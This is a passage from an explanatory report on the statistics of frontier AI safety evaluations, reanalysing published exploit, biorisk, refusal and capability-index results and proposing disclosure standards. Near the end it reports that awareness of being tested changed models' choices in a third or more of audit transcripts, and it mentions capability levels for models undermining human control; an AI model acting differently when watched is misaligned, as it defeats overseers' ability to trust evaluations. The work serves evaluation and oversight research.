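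threshold = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − π) × cost of a false alarm / (π × cost of a miss)]

The table applies this to a feared rise of 10 points with a prior probability of 10 percent. It gives the smallest observed rise that should trigger an alarm.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Standard error of 6 points | Standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 12.9 points | 5.9 points |
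| 10 times as high | 4.6 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 times as high | −3.7 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 times as high | −12.0 points | 3.1 points |

The negative numbers mean that the developer should take precautions even if the score falls slightly, because a small fall on the noisy test is only weak evidence against a 10-point rise. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a 10 percent chance of a miss is too high, and the developer needs good evidence of safety before going without precautions.

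With a standard error of 6 points, a threshold of five would be right only if a false alarm were about 115 times as harmful as a miss. That is hard to imagine for a dangerous-capability test. It is more plausible for a public accusation that a rival company's model is dangerous, because a false accusation could do lasting damage.

In the right-hand column, where a 10-point rise equals five standard errors, the best threshold moves by less than 3 points even if the weight given to a miss changes a thousandfold. With a test this precise, people who disagree about how bad a miss would be could still agree on what to do with most results.

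The prior and the harms assigned to a false alarm and a missed increase are guesses, and real increases vary in size. But a developer who picks five or 1.96 without considering those harms is still making an assumption about them, and writing the assumption down at least lets other people argue with it.

### Early-warning margins

Developers' safety policies allow for some of this uncertainty by triggering a warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protections. It also defines lower "alert thresholds", which leave a safety buffer and are designed to warn Google if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If AI progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

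Google has used this margin. According to a copy of the model card on ConductAtlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

A buffer of this kind has to cover growth between assessments as well as noise. For example, suppose the danger line is a score of 80 percent, a model could improve by 6 points before the next assessment, and the standard error is 4 points. The alert should then catch a model whose true score is 74 percent, since it could reach the line before it is assessed again. An alert set at 66 percent, about 1.96 standard errors below 74, would catch such a model about 97.5 percent of the time. A multiplier of five would put the alert at 54 percent, and many harmless models would trigger it.

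Google's alert thresholds may draw on expert judgement as well as test results, which makes the buffer harder for outsiders to check. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the definition of one level, for models that might undermine human control, as vague, and says it's unclear which evaluations would show whether a model had reached it.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced several specific requirements, including a "6× buffer", with more general ones, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be. At the same time, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that its models were far enough from the thresholds. This reverses the burden of proof, as a non-inferiority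 test does, but without a fixed margin by which outsiders could tell that the case had failed.

Anthropic applied similar reasoning when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than its earlier models had. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. It did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous.

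### What precaution costs

The best reason to keep worrying about false alarms is that precautions can use a lot of computing power and delay training. In August 2026 OpenAI added monitoring that uses about 20 percent extra computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These measures followed a real security incident as well as worrying test results. If chance alone could trigger measures like these two or three times per model, staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously, and the company would be tempted to raise the thresholds.

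Supporters of a strict standard can also answer the complaint that it misses real rises by building better tests. If a test is large enough that the smallest rise that matters equals five standard errors, a developer making 100 comparisons can set the threshold at 3.3 standard errors. The overall risk of a false alarm is then 5 percent, and the developer misses only about 4 percent of the rises that matter. This is a convincing reason to use five when choosing the size of a test, but it doesn't justify ignoring observed gaps smaller than five standard errors.

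Evaluations are often too small for such a test, though. With 39 items, one attempt per item by each model, and pass rates near one half, the standard error of the gap is about 8 points. A model with the same score as its predecessor could not pass a non-inferiority test with a margin below about 16 points. It seems reasonable for this uncertainty to count against the model, because developers can remove unnecessary controls after more testing but can't recall stolen weights.

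OpenAI took this approach with a model called Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet them. On September 1, after further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. One case can't show how often such precautions are unnecessary, but if OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have kept developing Astra under the weaker controls for 25 more days.

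## Published safety results tested against a threshold of five

Developers rarely publish a signal-to-noise ratio for their safety tests, but readers can often calculate one from the published scores, intervals and trial counts. Among results that Anthropic and Meta published in 2026, the ratio for a gap between two models ranges from about 0.2 to 29. Some of the tests were too small to produce a ratio of five, however the models behaved.

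### Exploits for Firefox

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a test of whether a model can turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into a working attack. The model receives crashes that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found in Firefox 147. It has to use them to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. The test runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox and other defences. The crashes fall into 50 categories. Each prompt names one category as a starting point, and each model gets five trials per category, or 250 in total.

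Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 221 trials, or 88.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 managed 8.8 percent, which is 22 trials. If all the trials were independent:

standard error of the gap = √(0.884 × 0.116 / 250 + 0.088 × 0.912 / 250) = 0.027

The gap is 79.6 points and the standard error is 2.7 points, so the ratio is 29.

By the same formula, eight independent trials for each model would have been enough for a ratio of five, but the formula overstates the ratio with so few trials. The nearest possible result is 7 passes out of 8 against 1 out of 8. Fisher's exact test gives that result a 1 in 198 chance if the models are equally good, equivalent to only 2.6 standard errors. Matching the strictness of a ratio of five takes about 20 trials for each model, with 18 passes against 2.

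The 250 trials may not be independent either. If all five trials in a category always ended the same way, each model would have only 50 independent trials, and the ratio would be 13. Reuse of the same bugs across categories is a more serious problem. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that took the same test, Anthropic reported that almost every successful trial used the same two bugs, whichever category it had started from. Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs in all. The June card does not report how many distinct bugs Mythos 5 used.

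This makes the test closer to 250 attempts at one item than to 250 separate items. The ratio of 29 accounts for run-to-run noise and leaves no real doubt that Mythos 5 is better at exploiting this collection of crashes, but it is weak evidence about other bugs. If Mythos 5 could exploit four bugs and Opus 4.8 none of them, the ratio for bugs in general would be √4, or 2, however many times the models tried.

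Anthropic checked how much the two favourite bugs mattered by removing their crashes and running the test again. Mythos Preview still beat the older models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than on the full set. After reading a few transcripts, the company suspected that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two best bugs, failed to exploit them, and done better once it had to look elsewhere. The score therefore depends a lot on which bugs are in the set.

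Another test in the June card has many more targets, about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw and exploit it. Mythos 5 gained at least some ability to write to the program's memory on 32.4 percent of the targets, compared with 18.2 percent for Opus 4.8, a lead of about 118 targets. The card doesn't show how many targets only one of the models managed, but it must be between 118 and 420, so the ratio is between 5.8 and 10.9 if the targets are unrelated. If targets within a project always had the same result, the ratio would be between 3.0 and 5.7. Mythos 5's advantage very probably extends beyond the Firefox crashes, though the published figures don't guarantee a ratio of five.

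Fable 5, the public version of the model, sends cybersecurity requests that its filters flag to Opus 4.8. This precaution is useful only if Opus 4.8 is much less dangerous. The evidence for that difference is good because several tests with different targets gave consistent results.

### Closer comparisons on the same test

Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8 percent of the Firefox trials, or 177 out of 250. The gap between it and Mythos 5 is 17.6 points, with a standard error of 3.5, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 5.0 if the trials are independent. If the five trials in each category always had the same outcome, the ratio would be 2.2.

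In a separate post about Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported 181 working exploits on this benchmark. If that was also out of 250 trials, the ratio would be 4.6. The difference between 177 and 181 is far smaller than the run-to-run noise, but it decides whether Mythos 5's lead passes a strict threshold of five. Whether it passed made no important difference here, since Anthropic restricted access to both models and described the newer one as only modestly ahead in cybersecurity overall.

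The definition of success can matter more than the number of trials. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 produced 221 full exploits and Claude Opus 5 produced 131, a gap with a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.6. The graders also gave half marks for control of the processor's registers, a step towards a full exploit. Mythos 5 earned at least half marks in 90.0 percent of trials and Opus 5 in 87.2 percent, a gap with a ratio of only 1.0. Mythos 5 is therefore much better at completing exploits, although the two models get at least partway about equally often.

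Mythos 5.1 produced 245 exploits in 250 trials, a ratio of 4.3 over Mythos 5. Anthropic called this a small increase and kept the model in the lower of its two cybersecurity risk tiers, but noted that it was getting closer to the upper one. The test can hardly measure any further progress, because a successor that succeeded in all 250 trials would lead Mythos 5.1 by only five exploits, a ratio of at most 2.2.

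Tests of whole attacks are much smaller because each attempt takes a long time. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but Mythos 5 never did. If Mythos 5 also had ten attempts, two equally good models would produce a gap like this in Mythos Preview's favour about one time in ten. That is equivalent to 1.3 standard errors. The institute drew no strong conclusion about Mythos 5's ability to attack such systems, which seems right.

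### A narrow gap in virology

Recent models differ by only a few points on the VCT. In the June card, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, Mythos Preview 0.57, Opus 4.7 0.50 and Opus 4.8 0.47. Anthropic described Mythos 5's score as an improvement over both Opus models.

The company refers readers to earlier cards for details of the test and doesn't repeat the number of questions or runs beside the scores. The ratio depends heavily on both. By Wang's rule of thumb for models that answer the same questions once, the 9-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 has a ratio of 1.8 with 100 questions, 3.1 with 300 and 5.7 with 1,000. A ratio of five would take about 770 questions. Averaging many runs could roughly double these ratios. Rounding also adds a little uncertainty, because scores printed as 0.56 and 0.47 could be 8 to 10 points apart.

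For the 3-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 under the updated test, the same range of sizes gives ratios from 0.6 to 1.9. The update allows a rough check, because the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 changed by 7 points from the old version to the new one. If chance alone caused that change, the standard error of a gap between two models would be about 7/√2, or 5 points, and a 3-point gap would have a ratio of 0.6. A single change is a very poor basis for estimating a standard error, and the new settings may have caused some of it. But both calculations support Anthropic's decision not to draw conclusions from the gap.

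The longer virology tasks are harder to interpret, because scores on the first one fall on both sides of its 0.80 threshold. Opus 4.7 scored 0.82, Mythos Preview 0.81, Mythos 5 0.77 and Mythos 5.1 0.81. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.022. If the four models were equally capable, this spread would be noise, and a score of 0.81 would be less than half a standard deviation above the threshold. Showing that a true score of 0.81 exceeds 0.80 with a signal-to-noise ratio of five could take as many as 38,000 attempts at the task.

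Anthropic read the answers and found that Mythos 5 tended to write shorter responses than Opus 4.7 and often skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewards, so the company did not treat the lower score as a real loss of ability. If that explanation is correct, part of the gap is a systematic error from the marking scheme. Anthropic applied its CB-1 protections to Mythos 5 regardless of why it scored lower.

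### Trials with people

Tests on human participants more directly measure what developers want to know, whether a model helps someone do harm, but they are also the smallest tests. In one of the Mythos 5 trials, seven chemists with PhDs had access to the model and three had only the internet. All ten worked independently on plans involving a novel chemical agent. External experts graded the results, and Anthropic concluded that the model provided "significant uplift" compared with the internet-only group.

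The card's summary of the trial doesn't give the ten scores, but the group sizes limit how strong the evidence from ranking them could be. There are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten, so if the model was assigned at random and made no difference, the three people without it would get the three lowest scores once in 120 trials on average. That is the most extreme ranking possible, and it is equivalent to 2.4 standard errors. Assuming that the scores follow a bell curve could give a larger ratio, but ten people are far too few to check that assumption. A ranking could meet a threshold as strict as five only with at least 25 participants, and only if everyone with the model did better than everyone without it.

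Another exercise paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and asked each pair to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outscored all the teams with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic called this the strongest sign from any single evaluation that the model might reach CB-2, the threshold for replacing rare experts, because the model seemed to have removed the specialists' advantage.

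If expertise made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, which corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.8. Each group would have a 1 in 20 chance of finishing entirely ahead of the other, and even that result would be equivalent to only 1.6 standard errors. The exercise therefore could not have shown a reliable specialist advantage, even if there was one.

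Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, although the graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from which group. A change of direction is unsurprising with so few teams. The results are consistent with no specialist advantage, a modest one, or even a fairly large one hidden by chance.

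These exercises also collect participants' opinions. After the Mythos 5.1 exercise, seven of nine participants (78 percent) said the task would have been impossible without the model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which was tested on different tasks, Mowshowitz quotes figures of 13 out of 16 (81 percent) for a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and 14 out of 16 (88 percent) for one about rare earths. The shares are almost the same, but we can't calculate a signal-to-noise ratio from them because no comparison group attempted the tasks without the model.

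Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 crossed CB-2, but called the decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models. It based its judgement on weaknesses the experts had described, such as poor judgement and few original ideas, but still tightened the biology safeguards on both models. That was a sensible precaution, since the trials were too small to settle the matter. All the exercises produced written plans, so they don't show whether the participants could have carried out those plans in a laboratory.

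### Meta's Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model (CWM), a model for writing and reasoning about code, with three open models that people could already download. Meta wanted to release CWM's weights so that anyone could download and run it, and argued that CWM would add little danger if it was no more capable than those three models.

One of the tests was the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Meta reported a 95 percent interval with each score.

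| Model | Score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | ± 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | ± 2.1 |
| CWM | 63.6% | ± 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | ± 2.1 |

Dividing each half-width by 1.96 gives the standard error, which is 1.12 points for CWM and 1.02 for Llama 4 Maverick. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is 1.52 points. CWM scores 6.9 points lower than Maverick, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 4.5. The ratio is 3.5 for the gap between CWM and Qwen3-Coder, and 1.4 for CWM's lead over gpt-oss-120b.

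The models answered the same questions, so the true ratios are probably higher. If sharing questions helped as much as it did in Kotawala's 40 pairs of models, the ratio for CWM and Llama 4 Maverick would be between 5.2 and 10.6. Readers can't narrow this range because of how Meta calculated its uncertainty.

For its chemical and biological tests, Meta asked each question several times and calculated its intervals with a bootstrap. A bootstrap can redraw the questions, the repeated answers to each question, or both. Meta acknowledges that its intervals combine the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions with the variation in a model's answers. Such intervals are fine for judging how precise one model's score is, but comparing two models requires knowing how much of the noise comes from the questions, because only that part can cancel out.

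The four intervals in the table have about the width that 2,000 independent answers would produce. If the test had far fewer questions than that, the calculation must have treated repeated answers to the same question as independent, and the intervals are too narrow.

Meta treated its hacking tests differently. Each model had ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench challenges, with 15 minutes per attempt. Meta counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, reasoning that real attackers also get more than one try. Llama 4 Maverick solved 7 challenges, Qwen3-Coder and CWM solved 10 each, and gpt-oss-120b solved 11. Meta published these totals without intervals.

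The ratio for CWM and gpt-oss-120b depends on how many challenges only one of them solved. Meta's results by difficulty show that this number is between 3 and 17. The totals differ by one challenge, so the ratio is between 1/√17 and 1/√3, or about 0.2 to 0.6.

A small ratio is weak support for Meta's argument, because the company needed to show that CWM was not much better than its rivals. On WMDP it can show this, because the whole 95 percent interval for the gap puts CWM at least 3.9 points below Llama 4 Maverick. On Cybench, gpt-oss-120b scored highest, and the upper end of the interval for CWM's advantage over it is somewhere between 6 and 18 points. CWM could therefore be noticeably better at hacking than all three rivals and still get this result. None of the four models fully broke into any of ten practice machines from the website Hack The Box, but ten machines are too few to rule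 out a 26 percent success rate for any of them.

Meta concluded that CWM was comparable to or below the other models and released it. The WMDP result supports that conclusion for knowledge. For hacking, Meta's case depended on CWM having no large hidden advantage, and Cybench was too small to rule one out. This matters more than usual because Meta can't take back weights people have already downloaded.

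### A capability index with intervals

Anthropic tracks overall progress with an index that combines many benchmark results into one number for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on this index. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports a score of 161.98 for Mythos 5.1, with a 95 percent interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Mythos 5 scores 159.46, with an interval from 156.30 to 165.46.

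The intervals extend further above the scores than below them, so a single standard error describes them only roughly. Dividing their total widths by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 2.8 for Mythos 5.1 and 2.3 for Mythos 5. The gap of 2.5 between the models then has a standard error of 3.6 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.7. If some benchmarks are unusually hard for both models, part of this noise will cancel and the ratio will be higher.

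However, the intervals are probably too narrow. Anthropic produced them by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. Any two of these selections share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would if each selection used entirely new benchmarks. For a simple average, the spread would be half the true standard error. If the same applies to the index, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to about 0.35.

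Anthropic used the index to argue that progress had not accelerated further since Mythos Preview, which did not require Mythos 5.1 to be better than Mythos 5. But with a standard error of 3.6, two models have to be 18 points apart for a ratio of five, and 18 points is more than half of the total rise since June 2024. The index can show a long trend across many models, but a comparison of two successive models would fail to detect almost any plausible acceleration.

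METR, a research organisation best known for estimating how long a task AI agents can complete, also assessed Mythos 5.1. Its findings appear in the card in words, without scores or intervals, so nobody can calculate a signal-to-noise ratio from them. METR said the model was markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, but below expert level on two tests that need more judgement. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion, based mostly on its staff's experience with the model.

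### Bad behaviour at or near zero

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with 300 requests for harmful help with elections. Without a system prompt (a product's standing instructions to its model), 99.67 percent of the responses were harmless, with an interval of ± 0.66 points. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 both scored 100 percent, and the card shows no interval beside their scores.

A rate of 99.67 percent is one harmful response in 300. The interval is the usual one for that count, but its upper end is 100.33 percent, which is impossible. The difference between one failure and none has a signal-to-noise ratio of only 1. For the 100 percent scores, 300 independent trials without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, and at about 5 percent with the stricter confidence level that corresponds to a threshold of five.

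The percentages also give clues about the number of trials. Opus 5 refused 0.17 percent of 300 harmless election requests, which is half of one request. It must have responded to each request at least twice, probably because Anthropic combined results with and without extended reasoning for models that offer both.

Anthropic concluded only that Mythos 5.1 refused nearly every harmful election request, and that conclusion doesn't depend on any difference between the models. A broader set of harmful requests, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, did show a difference. Mythos 5 gave harmless responses to 97.09 percent (± 0.20) and Mythos 5.1 to 94.67 percent (± 0.73), so the harmful share rose from 2.9 to 5.3 percent. The standard errors are 0.10 and 0.37 points, which gives the 2.4-point gap a signal-to-noise ratio of 6.3.

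That ratio exceeds five if the intervals are right. Their widths match what we would expect from about 3,600 independent trials for Mythos 5.1 and 27,000 for Mythos 5. If many of those trials are translations of the same request, and the intervals were calculated as if the trials were independent, the noise is larger than the intervals suggest. In the worst case, where all seven versions of a request always give the same result, the ratio would be 2.4.

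Most of Mythos 5.1's gap to Opus 5 comes from requests about illegal drugs, so the cause of the fall is also narrower than the overall score suggests. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injection, then gave specific advice on making an injection safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and many of the responses it marked as harmful discouraged drug use.

Anthropic treated the fall as real and argued that the system prompt on its Claude.ai website largely fixes it. With that prompt, the public version of the model scored 99.53 percent (± 0.08). This 4.9-point improvement has a signal-to-noise ratio of 13, or about 5 in the worst case for translations. The argument depends on the difference being real, and the evidence for that is strong. The argument doesn't cover developers who use the model without such a prompt, although Anthropic has other safeguards in production.

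Repeated prompts create a similar problem in a test of malicious coding requests, which ran 61 prompts ten times each. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 percent and Opus 5 refused 83.6 percent. Treating the 610 trials as independent gives a ratio of 3.5. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, there would be only 61 independent trials and the ratio would be 1.1. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as comparable to Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on this test and drew no conclusion from the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

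Awareness of being tested affected a real choice in 36 percent of the audit transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent of those for the newer Mythos 5.2, an increase that cheema calls substantial. The signal-to-noise ratio of this difference would be 1.0 with 100 separate transcripts per model and 3.2 with 1,000. Reaching five would take about 2,400 per model.

### The main results together

The ranges in the table cover the possibilities that the published figures leave open.

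| Comparison | Result | Ratio | Developer's conclusion | Did the conclusion need the difference to be real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox exploits: Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 | 221 and 22 of 250 | 29 for these crashes; about 2 at most for bugs in general, if only four were usable | Mythos 5 is far more capable, so the public version hands flagged requests to Opus 4.8 | Yes; other tests support it |
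| Firefox exploits: Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview | 221 and 177 of 250 | 2.2 to 5.0 | Mythos 5 is better at this test | No safeguard depended on it |
| VCT: Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 | 0.58 and 0.55 | 0.6 to 1.9 with 100 to 1,000 questions and one run | No meaningful difference | No |
| Chemistry trial: with the model and without it | Seven people and three people | At most 2.4 from rankings | The model gives significant help | Yes, but the safeguards had other support |
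| WMDP cybersecurity: CWM and Llama 4 Maverick | 63.6% and 70.5% | 4.5 if independent; probably 5.2 to 10.6 | CWM adds little risk | It needed CWM not to be much better, which the result supports |
| Cybench: CWM and gpt-oss-120b | 10 and 11 of 40 | 0.2 to 0.6 | CWM adds little risk | It needed CWM not to be much better, which the test could not show |
| Capability index: Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 | 161.98 and 159.46 | About 0.35 to 0.7, or more if noise cancels | No further acceleration | No, but the comparison could not have detected most accelerations |
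| Harmful requests: Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 | 94.67% and 97.09% harmless | 2.4 to 6.3 | Somewhat less safe without a system prompt | Yes |
| Harmful election requests: Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 | 1 and 0 harmful responses to 300 requests | 1 | Mythos 5.1 refuses nearly all of them | No |

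## What evaluation reports would have to disclose

Published safety results often give readers only enough information to calculate a range for the signal-to-noise ratio. Meta, for example, reported how many Cybench challenges each model solved but not which ones. If it had also reported the number that both CWM and gpt-oss-120b solved, readers could have calculated the exact ratio for that pair. Developers have figures like this after every test, so they could publish most of the missing information with almost no effort.

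### Working back from the ratio

The table lists what a reader needs to calculate the ratio for two models and judge it.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Number of items, and which ones belong together | 100 harmful requests worded five ways each can give as little information as 167 unrelated items |
| Trials per item for each model | Without it, nobody can tell how much more runs would reduce the noise |
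| Each model's score on the items both attempted | Otherwise the gap could come from items that only one model attempted |
| Standard error of the gap | Otherwise the reader has to guess how much noise the two scores share |
| Which noise the standard error includes | An error bar based only on repeated runs shows nothing about how the models would do on other items |
| Number of comparisons made | The largest of 30 gaps is weaker evidence than a single planned comparison |
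| Settings held fixed | Different memory limits, budgets or safeguards could have produced the gap |

Reports should also give the number of passes beside each percentage, because readers need the counts for exact calculations when a score is close to 0 or 100 percent.

A report that compares a score with a danger line has to explain where the line came from. A line that somebody chooses adds no noise, but many lines are the average score of a group of people, and a different group would have scored differently. The invented examples in STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, include a model that scores 47.3 percent (95 percent interval 42.1 to 52.5) and a group of 15 experts who average 62 percent (51.7 to 72.3). The model scores 14.7 points below the experts. The signal-to-noise ratio would be 5.5 if the experts' average were exact, but including the noise in that average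 lowers it to 2.5.

### Two error bars and one gap

Many charts give each model its own error bar, and readers check whether the bars overlap. This doesn't work when both models took the same items. If the two scores have equal standard errors and the models' item results have a correlation of r:

standard error of the gap = standard error of one score × √(2(1 − r))

The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the gap when the two error bars just touch, depending on the correlation and on what the bars show.

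| Correlation between item results | Bars show one standard error | Bars show 95 percent intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

In its summary of Miller's paper, Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. The same picture could therefore mean a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.7 or 5.1. Anthropic recommends that reports comparing models publish the average difference, its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation.

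The columns matter because developers often don't label their error bars. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that most error bars from AI companies show one standard error, which covers the true value only about 68 percent of the time. Arawjo also quotes a label in which Anthropic mentions "bootstrap sampling within problems" without specifying whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals.

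STREAM's examples have the same gap. In one of them, extra scaffolding raises a model's average from 47.3 to 52.6 percent, and each score has a 95 percent interval. The ratio for the 5.3-point gain is 1.5 if the scores are independent and 2.7 if their correlation is 0.7. The ratio could be higher still, because the model will probably find the same items hard with and without the extra scaffolding. The example would earn full marks for reporting uncertainty, but it doesn't give enough information to tell whether the scaffolding helped.

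### A sample entry

The entry below would be enough. It uses the imaginary troubleshooting test, and all its numbers are fictional.

| Field | Fictional value |
|---|---|
| Items | 400, in 100 groups of four; each group is about one experiment |
| Trials | 5 per item for each model, or 2,000 per model |
| Refusals and unfinished trials | 14 for the new model and 9 for the previous one, all counted as failures |
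| New model | 1,120 passes, 56.0%; standard error 3.0 points |
| Previous model | 960 passes, 48.0%; standard error 3.1 points |
| Gap on the shared items | 8.0 points; standard error 2.2; 95% interval 3.7 to 12.3 |
| Noise included | Run-to-run and item-sampling noise, with items grouped by experiment; run-to-run noise alone gives a standard error of 1.0 |
| Danger line | 60%, the average of 30 novices, with a standard error of 2.5 points; fixed before the test |
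| Comparisons | 24: two checkpoints on each of 12 tests |
| Settings | Same temperature, reasoning effort, token limit, tools and grader; safeguards removed from both models |

The ratio is 8.0/2.2, or 3.6. That is below the strict threshold of five but above 2.9, the threshold that keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent across 24 comparisons. A reader can therefore conclude that the new model is probably better at troubleshooting.

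A reader with less information would calculate a different ratio. If the report gave only the two scores and a separate standard error for each, a reader who treated the errors as independent would get 1.9. If it gave only the scores and the total number of trials, a reader who treated the trials as 2,000 independent draws for each model would get 5.1. If the only noise it reported was run-to-run noise, the reader would get 8.0, which is correct for these 400 items but not for troubleshooting in general.

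The entry also shows why the developer should decide before the test how to apply the danger line. The new model's score is 4 points below the line, but its 95 percent interval extends above it, to 61.9 percent. Once the noise in the novices' average is included, the 4-point gap has a signal-to-noise ratio of only 1.0. The model would be judged to lack the dangerous skill if only its score has to be below the line, but not if the whole interval does.

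### STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues published the STREAM reporting standard in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers chemical and biological tests and has 28 criteria, each scored as a full point, half a point or nothing. A developer earns half a point on uncertainty by reporting a measure such as a standard error or a confidence interval, and a full point by also reporting the number of runs. Separate criteria cover the number of items, the settings and the grading.

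This would provide much of the sample entry, but the developer can choose the measure of uncertainty and doesn't have to specify which noise it includes. In the example, a model averages 47.3 percent over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and an interval of 5.2 points either side. If that standard deviation describes the variation between runs, run-to-run noise alone would give nearly the same interval, about 5.1 points either side. A developer who copied the example could earn the full point and leave out item-sampling noise.

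For full credit under STREAM, a developer also has to state which scores would rule a capability in or out, justify them, and disclose whether it chose them before or after the test. McCaslin and colleagues think developers should choose them beforehand, but a developer that admits to choosing them afterwards can still earn full credit. Another criterion covers what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer had registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

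Their example of good practice lists five conditions that a developer sent to the UK and US government institutes before testing. A model that met three of them would go into a higher risk tier. One condition is an average improvement of at least 30 percentage points when novices use the model. A list like this would answer Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's unstated cut-offs. But the example doesn't allow for noise. Another condition is a score above the human expert average on at least two benchmarks, and a model exactly as good as the experts would score above their average on each benchmark about half the time.

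McCaslin and colleagues limit STREAM to the quality of reporting, so a report could get full marks even if the model is dangerous or its tests are badly flawed. That limit is right for a disclosure standard, as long as nobody treats the marks as a safety rating.

### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects results that are already public, matches up the different names people use for the same model or test, and shows readers what is missing. Developers don't have to fill in a new form. For each result, the software shows whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it is comparable with other reports of the same result. The design draws on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

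The comparability check warns readers when two scores differ by more than 5 percent, whatever the size of the test. Reuel and colleagues list this as a limitation. Suppose two laboratories each run the same agent once on the same 100 tasks, with as much run-to-run noise as *MultiVerse* found. The gap between their scores has a standard error of 4.7 points, so it would exceed 5 points about 29 percent of the time by chance. On 10,000 similar tasks, the standard error would be 0.47 points. A 4-point gap would then be more than eight standard errors, but it would not trigger a warning. Replacing the fixed 5 percent with a multiple of the standard error would address both the false warnings and the missed differences, but the software can only do that if the original reports include standard errors.

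### How often reports give these details

Arawjo cites a survey of 445 benchmark papers, only 16 percent of which ran any statistical test. Some of the others may have published error bars without a test, so the figure doesn't show exactly how many ignored uncertainty. The survey also covers academic benchmarks, not system cards.

Reuel and colleagues checked about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5 percent lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9 percent and the limit on output length from 95.6 percent. These are not minor details, because temperature alone can change a score by more than 10 points, as Bjarnason and colleagues found. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside group had published results. The outside groups gave 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average,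 and the developers gave none. (The software reads public databases and leaderboards, so some developers may have disclosed the settings elsewhere.)

Readers can rarely check one report against another, because 98.2 percent of the pairs had a result from only one organisation. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5 percent. None of the 635 benchmarks had a link to a preregistered plan.

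### Government guidance

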